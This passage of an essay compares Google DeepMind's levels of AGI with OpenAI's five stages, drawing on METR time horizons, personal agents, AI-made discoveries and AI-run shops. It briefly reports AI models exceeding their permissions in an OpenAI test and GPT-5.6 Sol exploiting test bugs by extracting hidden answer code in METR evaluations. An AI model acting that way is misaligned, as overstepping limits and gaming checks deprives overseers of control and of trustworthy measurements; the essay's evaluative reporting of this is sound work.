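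Some of these matches are doubtful. Few skilled businesspeople could multiply their money by ten in several months, so a system that did it reliably would be well above the 50th percentile. The charter's wording fits Virtuoso, but Morris and colleagues expect widespread job losses one level earlier, at Expert, as machines become able to replace people in more industries. An employer can replace staff with a system that does the job well enough at a lower price, even if it doesn't outperform 99% of the profession.

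How hard each level is to reach also depends on who counts as a skilled adult. The same system might be a Virtuoso at mathematics if everyone who passed a school course in it counts, but might not even be Competent if only people with doctorates in it do.

### How many tasks are "most"?

Morris and colleagues don't say which tasks belong in the test or how many a system has to pass. They first accept a system that passes "the majority" of a future benchmark, but later expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%. They call the exact figure an open research question.

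A system's level can depend on how many tasks must reach that level. Suppose a system scores at the 99th, 99th, 95th, 92nd, 90th, 75th, 60th, 52nd, 40th and 20th percentiles of skilled adults on ten tasks. Its rating depends on its fifth-best score (90th percentile) if five tasks must reach a level, and on its ninth-best (40th percentile) if nine must.

| Tasks that must reach the level | Deciding score | Rating |
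|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 99th percentile | Virtuoso |
| 5 of 10 | 90th percentile | Expert |
| 6 of 10 | 75th percentile | Competent |
| 8 of 10 | 52nd percentile | Competent |
| 9 of 10 | 40th percentile | Emerging |

This system's level depends on which of the paper's two phrases you use. A majority of ten tasks is six, which makes it Competent, but if "a very high percentage" means 90%, it is only Emerging.

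Under the nine-task rule, the system could improve to the 100th percentile on its eight best tasks and still be Emerging. If it instead went from the 40th to the 50th percentile on its second-worst task, it would become Competent. Under a strict rule, therefore, a system's level rises only when it improves on the tasks where it is weak.

The rating also depends on how the evaluator divides the tasks. Suppose one of the two tasks at the 99th percentile is programming, and the evaluator instead counts writing, checking, repairing and documenting code as four separate tasks, with the system scoring at the 99th percentile on each. There are now thirteen tasks, so a rule that 60% of them must reach a level requires eight. The eighth-best score is at the 90th percentile, which makes the system an Expert. Before the split, the same rule required six tasks and made the system Competent.

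A calculation by another Google DeepMind group makes it possible to try this with real models. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) compared two Gemini models with people on a mathematics competition and on ARC-AGI-1, an early set of visual puzzles based on Chollet's work. They measured how far each model's score was from the human average in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. If human scores follow a bell curve, that distance gives a percentile.

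Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the average in mathematics, roughly the 98th percentile (Expert), and 1.02 below it on the puzzles, roughly the 15th (Emerging). Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, reached the 98.9th percentile in mathematics, just short of Virtuoso, and about the 68th on the puzzles (Competent). If a level required both tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro would be Emerging and Gemini 3 Pro Competent, but if either task were enough, both would be Expert. Two tests are far too few to rate a general system, and Morris, Altman and colleagues offer the numbers only to illustrate their method.

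The same figures show why existing tests may not suit the upper levels. People averaged 64.2% on the visual puzzles, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. By this method, a perfect score would be 1.57 standard deviations above the average, or about the 94th percentile, so no system could earn a Virtuoso rating on this test.

Morris and colleagues describe the benchmark they want but don't supply one. It would cover language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social skills, creativity and the ability to learn. Some tasks would be open-ended, so people would have to judge the results. It would also be a "living benchmark", with an agreed way to add new tasks, because nobody can list everything a general system might do. They lean towards including dangerous abilities such as deception, tested in isolation, although a public test of this kind could help someone train a dangerous system.

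Morris and colleagues' rules for using the benchmark can conflict. An evaluator can show that a system is not an AGI at a given level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. But a system counts as an AGI at that level if it passes the majority of the benchmark. A system that passed 80% of the tasks and failed several ordinary ones would qualify under the second rule and be disqualified under the first. Morris and colleagues may mean that a few odd failures don't matter, since they say that individual people's abilities are uneven too. In that case, the first rule needs a minimum number of failures.

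"Levels of AGI" also leaves open whether some tasks, such as metacognitive ones, should be required. The general column is for systems that can do "metacognitive tasks like learning new skills", yet Hendrycks and colleagues later gave GPT-4 a score of zero for storing new long-term memories. On a strict reading, the chatbots of 2023 didn't belong in the general column. They could pick up a pattern from a few examples in a user's message, which is learning of a sort, but they lost it when the conversation ended.

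Morris and colleagues think the task may determine whether the people in the comparison should be allowed to use AI. They would compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative. By the same reasoning, a programming system should be compared with programmers who use AI to write code. The 50th percentile would then rise with every new model, and a system could drop a level without getting worse.

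### Is a system either narrow or general?

The matrix has five levels of performance above zero but only two columns for generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes in degrees. They argue that the degree matters because a failure in a system that works in many fields can spread between them, whereas a specialised system usually causes problems only in its own field. They propose five grades of generality above zero and apply them to four systems.

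| Grade | What the system can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One specific task | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks | A Waymo self-driving car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several fields that need different abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | Most fields of human cognitive work | None given |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks | None given |

The objection is a fair criticism of the matrix, but less so of the paper. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard, and that range can vary by any amount. The matrix reduces it to two columns, narrow and general, so a system that could do all the work of a law firm and nothing else would be in the same column as a spelling checker.

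Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grades have the opposite weakness, because they include no standard of performance. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both get G.3, although Claude can reason better and use other programs. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel record those differences on separate scales for goals and for effects on the world. G.4 is also so broad that a system could go from doing 55% of human cognitive work to 95% without changing grade.

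Suppose each of the ten tasks in the earlier example represents a different field. By the Competent standard, the system succeeds in eight of them, which is most, so its grade is G.4. By the Expert standard, it succeeds in only five, and its grade drops to G.3. Neither scale gives the share of tasks at each level of performance, which a full description would include.

### The levels of autonomy

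Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale because the same system may be safe as an adviser but dangerous if left to act alone. Each autonomy level describes a way for a person and an AI system to share work. They also give the AGI level that "unlocks" each one, meaning the level at which people could possibly or probably use it successfully.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | Unlocked by | Example risks |
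|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | No AI | Existing risks only |
| 1: Tool | The person is in control and automates routine parts | Using a search engine | Possibly Emerging Narrow AI, probably Competent Narrow AI | Loss of skills, disrupted industries |
| 2: Consultant | The AI has a substantial role, but only when asked | Summarising documents, helping to write code | Possibly Competent Narrow AI, probably Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Too much trust, manipulation |
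| 3: Collaborator | The person and the AI work as equals | Training with a chess program | Possibly Emerging AGI, probably Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI | Emotional attachment, rapid social change |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads and the person guides it or does parts of the task | Advancing scientific discovery | Possibly Virtuoso Narrow AI, probably Expert AGI | Mass job losses |
| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Autonomous personal assistants ("not yet unlocked") | Probably Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment, concentration of power |

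Confusingly, "Expert" is Level 3 on the performance scale but Level 4 on the autonomy scale. Higher performance corresponds only loosely to higher autonomy. A more capable system makes more levels of autonomy possible, but people still choose among them and may have good reasons to prefer a low one. For example, a teacher might ban AI from an exam even if an AI system could easily pass it.

The examples have aged quickly. The table lists helping to write code as a task for an AI consultant, which acts only when someone asks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. On a job that size, the AI does most of the work while people mainly set the goal and check the results, which is closer to Level 4.

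### Did personal assistants arrive too early?

People can now check the prediction in the last row of the autonomy table. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI announced personal agents called Dots, which compete with Meta's agent, Muse. They run on GPT-6 Astra, and each has its own computer in the cloud, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*. OpenAI says they can schedule meetings, arrange travel and debug computer systems, according to CBS News's *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) adds that they can send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects.

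These are mass-market products. OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers on its $20-a-month plan on 2 December, according to *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (Bonifacic, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, October 2026).

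On a plain reading, the prediction failed unless GPT-6 Astra is already a Virtuoso AGI, at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. The table gives "autonomous AI-powered personal assistants" as its example of Level 5, and companies now sell products that fit that description. For each of Levels 1 to 4, the table also lists a weaker kind of system that might be enough. It lists none for Level 5, which suggests that Morris and colleagues thought Level 5 required at least a Virtuoso AGI.

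However, Morris and colleagues meant more by Level 5 than the example conveys. They write that a fully autonomous AI "can act in an aligned fashion without continuous human oversight", meaning that it does what people want even when nobody is watching, and that it knows when to consult them. A company can sell an assistant that doesn't meet this standard. For example, a Dot that books the wrong flight because it didn't ask about the dates has acted alone, but it doesn't fit their description of Level 5.

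People also use the word "agent" more loosely now. In *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of how researchers evaluate agents, Lassiter and Bent (2026) quote OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". That definition doesn't require full autonomy or good judgement about when to ask the user. Lassiter and Bent note that people use the word both for systems that merely call on other software and for systems that pursue a goal through many steps.

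It is less clear whether Dots and Muse meet the stricter standard. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* suggests that users should limit what a Dot does, but human assistants also act on their own within rules such as a spending limit. Better evidence, which sales and account numbers can't provide, would be how often a Dot finishes a job without asking for approval, how often the user would have objected, and whether it asks at the right moments.

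If Dots fall short of Level 5, the closest fit is Level 4, in which the AI leads and a person guides it. This only slightly helps the table's prediction, because in the table Level 4 becomes likely with Expert AGI. Morris and colleagues do say that a general system may unlock higher levels of autonomy for the particular tasks it does well. By that reasoning, an assistant that is excellent at calendars and travel could manage them alone while its model was only Emerging overall. They are probably right, but this exception makes the prediction almost impossible to disprove, because nearly any early success could count as one of a system's strengths.

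It seems that the table was wrong about when such assistants would go on sale, while its claim about agents that people can safely leave alone remains untested. The table combined how much a system does without a person with how far people can trust it to do so, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel separate the two. The top grade of their autonomy scale requires only that a system can do all its tasks without oversight, and they warn that this is undesirable unless people have limited its abilities and effects and made sure that it is aligned. An unreliable assistant with nobody in charge of it could be fully autonomous on their scale but not on Google DeepMind's.

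### Where newer models belong

The revised table of June 2024 still listed every general level above Emerging as "not yet achieved". The closest thing to a later placement by the same researchers is in "From AGI to ASI", a June 2026 paper co-written by Legg and Allan Dafoe, who both worked on the levels. "From AGI to ASI" uses "AGI" to mean Competent AGI and describes current models as "already superhuman in many respects (but not yet general enough)". That would leave the best models of June 2026 at Emerging, the same level as the ChatGPT of 2023. In December 2025, Legg gave "minimal AGI" a 50% chance by 2028, which also implies that he thought nobody had built it yet.

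Genewein and colleagues changed the threshold slightly when they borrowed it, describing Competent AGI as "median human-level" on most cognitive tasks. The original compares a system with the median *skilled* adult, so the newer wording is easier to meet on tasks where most people lack the skill. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues, who include Morris, Dafoe and Legg, also moved to a broader sample of adults and called the levels a "first step". A model could therefore be Competent under the newer wording but still Emerging under the old one.

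Even with the easier comparison, the level doesn't reflect most of what changed between 2023 and 2026. Genewein and colleagues list cases in which AI constructed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Morris and colleagues had named mathematics as a weakness of the 2023 models. A scale that gives both generations the same level mainly measures the tasks that models still do badly.

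The overall rating can be useful to an employer who wants to hand over any task and needs to know how bad the system is at its worst ones. It is a poor guide to danger, because a person who wants to break into a computer needs the system to be good at only that. Morris and colleagues warned that a system might acquire strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning. They recommended that developers publish the mix of levels a model reaches on different tasks, which would distinguish a chatbot that writes short essays from one that finds security flaws, even if both were Emerging overall.

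Other writers have repeated the original ratings as though they were current. In 2025, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarised the levels and gave "ChatGPT4.5" as an example of Emerging AGI. Morris and colleagues can't have assessed GPT-4.5 in their table, because OpenAI released it in February 2025, eight months after the table was last revised. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, from June 2026, still reports in the present tense that Google DeepMind places frontier language models at Emerging. This mistake is easy to make because the table lists "ChatGPT" without a version number. The ChatGPT available in December 2026 was a different system from the one that Morris and colleagues rated.

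## Are OpenAI's five stages really levels, and did they arrive in order?

OpenAI's scale sorts AI systems by the kind of work they do, whereas Google DeepMind's compares them with skilled people. In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff five stages, from chatbots to AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* quotes the short wording of the stages from an OpenAI document that Bloomberg reproduced. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) describes the second stage more fully, and Quartz does the same for the third.

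| Stage | Short wording | Fuller description |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Chatbots | "AI with conversational language" | None |
| 2: Reasoners | "human-level problem-solving" | Does basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3: Agents | "systems that can take actions" | Acts on a user's behalf for "several days" |
| 4: Innovators | "AI that can aid in invention" | None |
| 5: Organizations | "AI that can do the work of an organization" | None |

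According to Quartz, OpenAI's leaders could change the stages after feedback from employees, investors and the board. The leaders told staff that the company was at Stage 1 and close to Stage 2. They didn't mark any stage as AGI, even though the company exists to build AGI. Goldman asked whether AGI would come with Stage 5, Stage 4 or an unannounced sixth stage.

The stages have no pass marks either. Axios said that "human-level problem solving" could be as hard to specify as AGI. A program that books a restaurant table takes an action, so it meets the short wording of Stage 3, but it may be far from able to work alone for several days. Stage 4 also has two versions. In OpenAI's document, an innovator only has to "aid in invention", which a good search engine can do. Two months later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went through the stages at a T-Mobile event. McKay's *Sam Altman says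 OpenAI's o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path* lists the innovators in that talk as "capable of new scientific discoveries", which is much harder.

### What makes a list a ladder?

Stages form a ladder if any system that passes one must also have passed all those below it. School arithmetic comes close, because a child who can do long division can almost certainly subtract, so a teacher who has seen the division doesn't need to test subtraction. Sports are different, because a good swimmer may never have learned to ski.

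If a system can pass or fail each of OpenAI's five stages, there are 32 possible patterns. Only six of them fit a ladder, where a system that passes one stage also passes all the earlier ones. The other 26 skip at least one stage. Suppose a system can hold a conversation, solve hard problems and make discoveries, but can't work alone for several days. If OpenAI put it at Stage 4, customers would expect an agent they could leave alone, but a Stage 2 rating would leave out its ability to make discoveries.

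Even if OpenAI's stages had arrived exactly in order, they might not be a ladder. Radios reached most homes before televisions did, but a television works in a house without a radio. Arrival out of order would be more informative. If some system passes Stage 4 before any system has passed Stage 3, that system has a gap at Stage 3, and the list can't be a ladder.

Another way to order capabilities is to look at where systems fail. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, tested AI models on 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated online shop for computer parts. They sorted the failures into five levels: using tools, planning, adapting when a plan fails, keeping to the facts, and common sense. Weak models mostly failed at the first two levels and strong models at the last two.

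Even though this order came from data, Ritchie and colleagues call progress through it "not strictly linear", and strong models still made occasional mistakes with basic tools. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to keep to the facts when it looked up a customer with an email address it had made up, but then adapted by searching another way and recovered. The researchers' order also starts with using tools and ends with a kind of reasoning, whereas OpenAI put reasoning before action. If OpenAI had similar evidence for its order, it doesn't appear in the press reports.

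### Can an organisation come before an inventor?

In July 2024 David Manheim, who works on AI policy, argued against the order of the five stages, which he saw as different uses for AI, or different ways its development might go, rather than levels. Many people can act for others without being able to solve problems at the level of a doctorate, and grocery shops, taxi companies and factories often run without employing anyone who has one. Manheim therefore thought that GPT-5, then unreleased, might be able to do the work of an organisation but not innovate, act as an agent without doctorate-level reasoning, or innovate but not work alone for days.

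These examples show that the definitions of the stages don't set their order, but they leave open the order in which AI will reach them. A taxi dispatcher without a doctorate still has a lifetime's experience of traffic, customers and money, and an AI system may lack the equivalent.

The best defence of the scale is that OpenAI never needed the stages to follow a strict order. The order might describe the company's product plan, or how the abilities usually appear. There are good reasons to expect roughly this order. A language model learns from text, so conversation comes early. A model that reasons well makes fewer mistakes at each step of a long job and notices more of the ones it makes, so better reasoning should produce better agents. An AI organisation would presumably be many agents working together.

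Altman made a version of this argument in September 2024, when he said that Stage 2 would make it possible to reach Stage 3 quickly. METR's measurements, discussed below, are consistent with that. The length of software task that the best models could finish doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but about every four months when measured from 2023. Companies also spent far more on computing in those years and trained models specifically to use tools, so reasoning may not be the main cause.

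Even if OpenAI's stages usually arrive in order, that order is less useful than a scale on which reaching one level means having met all the levels below it. It can help an investor guess what OpenAI will sell next. But a hospital couldn't conclude from it that a system which has made a discovery is also safe to leave in charge of appointments, so the hospital would still have to test that separately.

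### From o1 to agents that run for days

OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024. It works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. Altman connected o1 with Stage 2 but called it the "GPT-2 stage" of the new approach, a reference to a weak early model from 2019. By his account, Stage 2 had only begun.

It is hard to say when Stage 2, "Reasoners", was completed. GPT-5, a 2025 model, got full marks for mathematics on Hendrycks and colleagues' test. Ritchie and colleagues asked the same model to find support tickets that belonged under "returns". In one ticket, a parent wrote that a child had bought something without permission, the package had just arrived, and the family needed a refund. GPT-5 found the ticket but did not put it under "returns". A shop assistant would have recognised it as a return, because the customer had the goods and wanted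 the money back. Whether GPT-5 was a Reasoner depends on whether Stage 2 covers problems like this or only the kind that appear in examinations.

Agents that took actions were common by 2025, but they didn't work alone for long. Ritchie and colleagues cite a survey of 306 people who build or run agents, in which 68% of the agents in use took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. In their own December 2025 tests, the best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of the tasks.

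Much longer runs were possible by September 2026. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school who had early access to GPT-6 Astra, found that it could work on a single job for several days, according to Huxiu. One of his examples was a website with a walk-through reconstruction of the Library of Alexandria that included readable scrolls and competing theories of how the library was lost. Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots went on sale soon afterwards.

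If Stage 3 means only that an agent can act for several days, Astra passed it. But running time is a poor measure of ability, because a slow program might take three days to do what a fast one does in an hour. An agent can also use its time badly. In another of Huxiu's examples, OpenAI asked two models to build a job-search website for someone changing careers. The older model worked for over 13 minutes without asking anything. Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person wanted to enter.

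An agent working alone also has to stay within its instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement on one test, which OpenAI designed and ran itself.

### How METR measures the length of a task

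METR's time horizon is a better measure of Stage 3 because it measures how much work an agent completes rather than how long it runs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives each AI agent the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success on a task from how long the task took the professionals. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it predicts an 80% chance.

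METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against several misreadings. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. Nor does it mean that the agent can do any two-hour office job, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can check, and agents do worse on messier work. The human times are those of a capable newcomer, such as a freelancer in their first week, rather than someone who already knows the project.

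The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model may do much better or worse on any one of them. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who could recognise the tasks it always completes could rely on it for those.

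Huxiu gives GPT-6 Astra horizons of about 12 hours at 50% reliability and 70 minutes at 80%. METR's page doesn't confirm these figures, since its last listed update is from May 2026, before Astra's release. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the same 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026. Huxiu may have attached the older model's result to Astra, or the two models' results may happen to match. The figures still illustrate how requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon.

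METR's standard curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, b is about 0.59. The rest of the table follows from the formula.

| Required success rate | Longest task, in human working time |
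|---|---|
| 40% | About 24 hours |
| 50% | 12 hours (Huxiu's figure) |
| 80% | 70 minutes (Huxiu's figure) |
| 90% | About 18 minutes |
| 95% | About 5 minutes |

If "several days" means at least three eight-hour working days, Astra would reach Stage 3 only if a 40% success rate were enough. To meet an 80% requirement, which is still low for an assistant that handles money or medical appointments, it would have to improve about twentyfold.

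The lowest rows are rough. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. Tasks that take a person two minutes and tasks that take 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. A jump in the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold.

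The top row is worse, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the set of tasks it was using. Three working days is 24 hours, so the test couldn't establish whether any model had reached Stage 3, even at a 50% success rate. One reason the long measurements are unreliable is that few long tasks have been timed with people. When METR (2026) revised the test in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. Cotra gives the range of uncertainty for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours, or from less than a day's work to more than a week's.

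Cheating makes the problem worse. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it often exploited bugs in the test instead of solving the task, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The 50% horizon is about 11 hours if METR counts those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discards them, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. By the three-day standard, the first figure puts Sol below Stage 3 and the other two put it above.

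The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR's data can therefore support the claim that agents are rapidly approaching Stage 3 much better than any claim about which month they reached it.

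### Do agents do as well at real work?

OpenAI's figures for its own research staff are lower than the benchmark would suggest. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, while the formula above predicts about 70% for a three-hour task. Results also vary a lot by type of work. The agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs, which involve watching whether a new model is learning properly, but at 25% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models.

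In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses such data to argue that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what agents can do. At 80% reliability, Naam's ratios imply a time horizon of about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's trend gives 26.7 hours for the same period.

The gap is too large to dismiss, but part of it may come from the tasks themselves. Naam acknowledges the objection that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask for an experiment that no one could get to work, while METR's tasks mostly have a known solution. To separate impossible tasks from the agents' failures, OpenAI would have to publish how often its human researchers finish the same tasks.

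Outside tests support the same conclusion, though. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual work from Epoch AI, a research institute. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. I think that, as of late 2026, Stage 3 has been reached if it requires only that agents keep working for several days, but not if their work over that time must be dependable.

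### Discoveries before dependable agents

AI had made real discoveries by then. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved ten open mathematical problems, one of them open since 1999. According to Huxiu, OpenAI published 249 pages of manuscript along with proofs that a computer can check step by step. The company had reason to be careful, because in October 2025 one of its vice-presidents had posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems. OpenAI deleted that post after the mathematician who kept the list of problems pointed out that the model had only found solutions in existing papers.

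A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was produced with AI in November 2026. The same month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a new algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects everything in a network, such as the least cable needed to join a group of villages. The algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists had looked for one like it for decades. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes the three researchers' statement that the main ideas came from GPT-6.2 Astra "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify.

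These results meet either wording of Stage 4, at least in mathematics and computer science. The stages therefore arrived in order if Stage 3 only requires taking actions, which agents were doing in 2025, but not if it requires dependable work over several days. The looser wording of Stage 4, which only requires aiding invention, also admits systems that fail Stage 1. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was helping biologists years before o1, and it can't hold a conversation. OpenAI could fairly answer that the scale is for general systems, but even GPT-5 modestly aided invention in 2025 by searching through old papers.

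Discoveries might come before dependable agents because a model needs to find a proof only once, provided that a correct proof is easy to recognise. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 60 attempts will produce at least one correct proof about 95% of the time. A shop manager, however, has to pay the rent correctly almost every month to keep the shop. Repeated attempts help less in practice, because a model that fails a problem once is more likely to fail it again, but finding a proof still requires less reliability than running a shop.

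Training adds to it, because developers use reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. In this method, a model tries a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises new METR tests of work that is harder to check. METR asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results come from a METR report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose title also describes the capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

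A model might therefore be an Innovator in mathematics but not in research design, and the stage names don't distinguish between fields. Manheim had raised the possibility of an innovator that can't work alone for days. By late 2026, that fairly described the best models in fields where computers can't check their work.

### Can AI run a shop?

Trials of AI-run businesses, several of them by Andon Labs, bear on Stage 5. Around the middle of 2025, the company installed an AI-operated vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office to see whether an agent could run a business without human input. The agent did badly at first. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, recounts that it sometimes invented the address for its payment account, so customers' money never reached it. When employees asked for tungsten cubes, it began selling metal objects at a loss, without checking what they cost.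 It also told a customer it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blazer and a red tie.

Within a year, Andon Labs had moved on to AI-run shops and cafes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). The best documented is Andon Market, a shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the founders gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. It also made scheduling mistakes and placed large orders the shop didn't need.

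Luna, the AI agent that runs a San Francisco shop, is closer to a manager than to a whole organisation. It handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, but Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes human attendants who greet customers and restock the shelves. The company's launch post, quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*, says it handed the space to Luna to "do whatever it wanted with it", but the company had signed the lease. The operators' accounts are more modest than some of the headlines. In Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, co-founder Axel Backlund says the aim is to understand how AI models behave in situations that will become common.

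Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders told KTVU this was unlikely. Huxiu reports that the shop instead lost about $62,000 in its first four months, a figure Andon Labs does not give in these accounts. At that rate, the shop would use up the original $100,000 six to seven months after opening. Huxiu also reports that the shop fell behind on its rent and that Luna approved staff leave without checking whether it should.

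Many new shops lose money in their first months, and San Francisco is an expensive place to open one, so the loss by itself proves little. A fair comparison would give human managers the same budget and similar sites, with more than one shop on each side. The unpaid rent and the careless approval of leave are better evidence against Luna, because a competent manager avoids both even in a bad year.

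Stage 5 sets no standard for how well an AI system has to do the work of an organisation. Luna did much of a manager's work for months, and that could count even though it did the work badly, since a company can be badly run. If the work has to be good enough for the business to survive, Andon Market hadn't shown by September 2026 that Luna's work met that standard.

The shop also supports Manheim's point about grocery stores, because Luna's job didn't require inventing anything. If a later version of Luna makes a steady profit without being able to discover anything, it will have passed Stage 5 without passing Stage 4. Meanwhile, the models that found new proofs in 2026 did so without managing any staff.

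### What OpenAI tracks now

By autumn 2026, OpenAI was publicly measuring its progress by other milestones. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, connects the launch with the definition of AGI in the company's charter, not with one of the five stages. It is unclear whether OpenAI still uses the stages internally.

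OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published three days after the launch, sets out two goals. The first, which OpenAI considers met, is an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The second is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. METR (2026) examined a rival model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, before its release and thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was not certain.

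These goals are easier to check than the five stages, because they concern one occupation and the second goal has a date. They are also closer to being levels, since a system that can do a researcher's whole job should be able to do an intern's. But the definition of the intern, like that of Stage 3, gives a length of task without a success rate, so it is unclear whether an agent that finishes 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided would qualify.

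## What does the highest level mean?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind end their scales with different achievements, and a system could reach either one without the other. OpenAI's last stage is AI that can do the work of an organisation. Google DeepMind's highest general level is superintelligence, which Morris and colleagues describe as doing a wide range of tasks "at a level that no human can match".

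An AI system that could take a small hotel's bookings, order its food, draw up its rotas and pay its taxes as well as an ordinary manager would be doing the work of an organisation, but it would be only Competent at those tasks on Google DeepMind's scale. A system might also outperform every mathematician, doctor and lawyer and still be unable to run a hotel. Google DeepMind's general levels require a given performance on most tasks, not all, so running a business could be one of the exceptions.

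In 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that within ten years AI systems might both surpass experts in most fields and "carry out as much productive activity as one of today's largest corporations", according to *Linkpost governance of superintelligence by OpenAI*. They called such systems superintelligence.

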